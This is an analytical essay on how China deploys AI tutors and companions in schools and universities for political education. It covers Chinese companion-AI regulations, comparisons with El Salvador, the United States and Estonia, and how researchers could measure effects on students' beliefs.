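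In another lesson, Sun's groups used AI to generate pictures of the same historical event. One showed a crowd, another men whispering around a lamp, and a third a newspaper seller. Sun told the class that none of the pictures was wrong, since each reflected its makers' impressions, and then used the textbook to show them what had really happened. He also uses the chatbot's factual mistakes to teach students to check what AI tells them. This habit is useful to the Party when students use foreign chatbots, but it might also lead them to question what the Party's own chatbots tell them.

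Students do not always use AI to learn. Li, the teacher at Ningbo, finds that some of her students look up the answer on AI as soon as she asks a question, and a few hand in homework that AI has written.

### Companions on campus and tutors in schools

Some universities give students an AI companion outside class. A report carried by Sina in October 2026, *大连理工大学打造全场景AI学伴智能体平台* (Dalian University of Technology builds an AI learning companion platform), describes Lian Xiaoli, a system the university developed with the technology company Tencent. All undergraduates who entered in 2026 have access to it. The university presents the system as a way to change how it trains students and does not mention political education in its description.

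Other companions have an explicit political purpose. Fan Qianrou (2026), of the School of Marxism at Hunan University of Science and Technology, says that chatbots at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China combine a library of political doctrine with psychological counselling. Students can use them on their phones at any hour. Her opinion piece in Heilongjiang Daily, *人工智能推动高校思政教育提质增效的路径* (Ways for AI to improve political education at universities), also suggests that such chatbots send students political material chosen for them on holidays and anniversaries.

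A student who uses the same chatbot for doctrine and counselling could come to trust the doctrine more, or trust the counselling less if she thinks the chatbot reports to the political staff. Fan gives no figures on how many students use these systems or what they ask.

Most AI used in schools is for ordinary teaching. Global Times' *MuduoLLM (Shicheng Wanxiang)* (2026) describes a model that Beijing Normal University and the education company TAL developed with guidance from Beijing's education commission. More than 300 schools in the city have adopted it. It writes lesson plans and asks pupils questions that lead them towards an answer. Its developers built it around the national curriculum, which includes political lessons, so it presumably handles those too. But Global Times, a state newspaper, stresses the time the model saves teachers.

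State media also report large numbers for AI courses. These courses teach pupils about AI, so the figures can mislead readers about how many pupils learn from an AI tutor. According to Xinhua's *AI takes root in basic education, nurturing future innovators*, more than 1,400 schools in Beijing had introduced AI courses by December 2025, reaching about 1.83 million pupils. In Tianjin, fourth- and eighth-graders must take one AI class a week.

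Systems that adapt to individual pupils exist on a smaller scale. Xinhua's *China strives to cultivate tech-savvy generation in AI-driven classrooms* describes 18 schools in a Shenzhen district that were testing personalized homework and automatic essay marking in 2025. Modern Ghana's *Beyond the Algorithm* reports that a Beijing high school uses AI to track pupils' activity in its digital learning systems. Teachers receive a report on each pupil and set homework to match. A school could use some of the same technology to identify pupils who avoid questions about the Party, but neither source reports anyone doing so.

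### Uneven adoption

Reuters found large differences between Chinese schools in how they use AI. Its reporters visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and read over 100 academic papers and procurement records. Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education. Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of teaching on AI skills a year in every grade, and two poorer regions, Ningxia and Gansu, plan to include AI in important entrance exams by 2027. But Ted Mo Chen, chief of staff at the education technology company ClassIn, told Reuters that "implementation is all over the place" and that few schools he had visited used AI well.

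The Beijing New Talent Academy, a private school that charges $39,000 a year, uses AI to educate entrepreneurs. One 13-year-old there has used AI to build more than 200 apps, pitches his ideas to real investors, and idolizes Elon Musk. The school developed its own classroom model from features of popular Chinese systems. The state is interested in this kind of education more as a way to compete with the United States than as a way to teach doctrine.

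A rural high school in Funan County, Anhui province, is closer to the situation the strong claim describes. It has too few qualified teachers, so its 4,000 pupils learn their core subjects from AI-generated lessons on tablets. Most are children of migrant workers, who may spend much of the year in distant cities. An AI tutor there would therefore face less competition from parents and teachers than almost anywhere else. The headmaster said that AI never makes a pupil feel stupid for asking a basic question, and he estimated that at least 200 other schools were trying similar systems.

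Even the school in Funan relies on general models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, which have to follow China's content rules. A model can follow those rules without actively promoting the Party's ideology, which is presumably why the ministry also wants specialized models. Wang Shuai complains that some universities buy general AI products because they are fashionable, without adapting them to political education, and that the text used to train political "AI teachers" is poorly checked.

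AI monitoring is spreading along with AI tutors. Guizhou is bringing facial recognition and behavioural analysis into classrooms, and Yunnan plans to have AI record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. Reuters doesn't report that either province uses these systems to look for political doubt. Recordings could also reveal what teachers say, and teachers who know this will find it harder to depart from the textbook.

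The available spending figures do not show how much went on political education. Reuters found procurement documents worth at least $31 million over the past year for AI classroom equipment, training and platforms. With almost 200 million pupils in Chinese schools, that is about 16 cents per pupil. The true figure is probably much higher because thousands of local governments do their own buying. The consultancy iResearch put all spending on digital education in 2025 at just under $83 billion, but that includes much besides AI.

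### Is China using companions or restraining them?

China has had rules on human-like AI services since 15 July 2026. They apply to systems that imitate a person's character and try to form an emotional relationship with the user, which covers most commercial AI companions.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on AI companions for comment. Companies would have to train the companions on text that fits the core socialist values and reflects traditional Chinese culture. The rules would ban companions from producing content that endangers national security, encouraging self-harm or manipulating users emotionally. Companies could not design them to replace people's social lives or make users dependent, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous conversation.

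The draft was stricter about minors. A company would need a guardian's explicit consent before giving a child emotional companionship. It would have to offer a mode for minors with time limits, and guardians would be able to see a summary of the child's use and block particular characters. Companies would also have to identify users who were probably minors and switch them to this mode. Regulators often change drafts before they take effect, so these provisions are better evidence of what worried the authorities than of companies' exact duties now.

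The draft gives parents a way to switch companions off, which a government would be unlikely to start with if it wanted companions to raise children in its ideology. The draft seems to reflect officials' fears that young people will become addicted or withdraw from other people, and their reluctance to let private companies have this kind of influence over them. This is evidence against the idea that China is already using emotional attachment to an AI to indoctrinate people.

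A less reassuring interpretation is that the requirement on training text means every legal companion should at least avoid contradicting the Party, while restrictions on commercial companions leave more room for official ones. The ministry's plan calls for learning companions while the regulator is limiting emotional ones. A school tutor that counts as an educational tool and does not try to befriend pupils may escape the strictest rules.

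However, that distinction also has a drawback for the state. A tutor that stays businesslike, reminds pupils to take breaks and reports to their parents would be less likely to win the affection that might make a child believe it. Some of the measures that make companions safer therefore also make them less influential.

### El Salvador, the United States and Estonia

Other governments have less control over the models in their schools. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. They promised tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each child, and did not list political loyalty among the programme's aims.

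Nayib Bukele's government has some reason to want loyal voters, since its allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. But Grok is trained by xAI, an American company whose decisions could change what Salvadoran children hear about politics. The government can influence lessons through the curriculum and any instructions it agrees on with xAI. It would have more trouble correcting political bias from Grok's training.

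The United States has separate federal policies on patriotic education and AI in schools. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order against "radical indoctrination" in schools. It promoted patriotic education, which it defined as an accurate and inspiring account of the country's founding and history. An order in April 2025 set up a task force on AI education, encouraged teacher training and created a national AI competition for students. It included no guidance on what an AI tutor should teach about American history.

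A third order, in July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Critics see it as an attempt to impose the administration's own idea of neutrality. The order covers only models the federal government buys, so it does not directly decide what schools use, though companies may prefer to sell one version to everyone, including schools. Federal law also forbids federal officials from controlling what schools teach. According to Reuters, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes American guidance on AI education as decentralized and non-binding. A future administration could try to influence teaching by attaching conditions to grants, but the states and local districts that choose most teaching materials disagree sharply about politics.

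Estonia's AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe) began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 tenth- and eleventh-grade pupils access to AI tools. The government runs it with private partners, and OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT for education. Its stated purpose is to help pupils learn and prepare them for work.

| Country | Who trains the model | Is political doctrine a stated aim of using AI in schools? |
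|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese companies and universities, under state rules and review | Yes, alongside many other aims |
| El Salvador | xAI | No |
| United States | Various companies, with schools and districts choosing | No, though a separate policy promotes patriotic education |
| Estonia | OpenAI, in the original agreement | No |

Estonia sponsors a national AI tutor without trying to indoctrinate pupils. Pupils who distrust an answer can search the web or ask a competing chatbot, and their parents can vote against the government that bought the service. El Salvador has less political competition, so its Grok programme deserves closer attention, especially if the government gains more control over the chatbot's answers in class.

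Of the four countries, only China has both the stated aim and the legal power to make developers follow it. It also restricts the foreign sources that pupils could use to check an AI tutor's answers.

### Has anyone measured a change in belief?

The Chinese government's aims are well documented, and universities and schools have installed at least some of the systems it wants. None of the reports on those systems measures whether students believe more of the Party's doctrine after using them. The reports give teachers' descriptions of lively classes, developers' counts of schools, and officials' counts of courses. Wang Zhen, a professor at Beijing Normal University, says the field still needs standards for judging whether AI in political education is effective.

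Research on ordinary learning suggests that installed systems may not work as intended. Reuters describes a study of nearly 27,000 Chinese teenagers in which those who adopted AI scored 18 percent higher on homework, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. The largest falls were in the social sciences. In a survey of more than 320,000 pupils, those who used AI at least three times a week did worse on memory, comprehension and analysis than those who used it less.

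Neither finding shows that AI caused the difference, since pupils who were already struggling may have turned to it for help. But if pupils let AI do the work, one would expect higher homework marks and lower exam marks. If the same thing happens in politics lessons, pupils will hand in better essays about the Party but remember less of its doctrine, and a ministry that judged the programme by those essays would think it was succeeding.

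A proper test would need many more students than a single class. Suppose researchers randomly assign students to lessons with or without an AI tutor and then measure their trust in the government. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *δ* standard deviations at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

students. Rewriting China's politics textbooks changed trust in officials by 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 250 students in each group. An effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300. With one class of 50 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, over twice what the new textbooks achieved. The real numbers would have to be higher still, because students in one class share a teacher and influence one another.

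China has enough students for such a study, and because AI is spreading unevenly, researchers could compare provinces even without random assignment. Researchers used the staggered introduction of the new textbooks in the same way. The comparison would be harder with AI, because provinces and schools that adopt it early may be richer or better run, and many pupils already use a chatbot at home whatever their school does. The ministry's plan calls for continuing "AI social experiments" and for scientific assessment of how technology affects education, so officials may eventually collect suitable data. To learn about pupils' beliefs, they would have to ask about the Party itself and convince pupils that honest answers would not go into their digital records.
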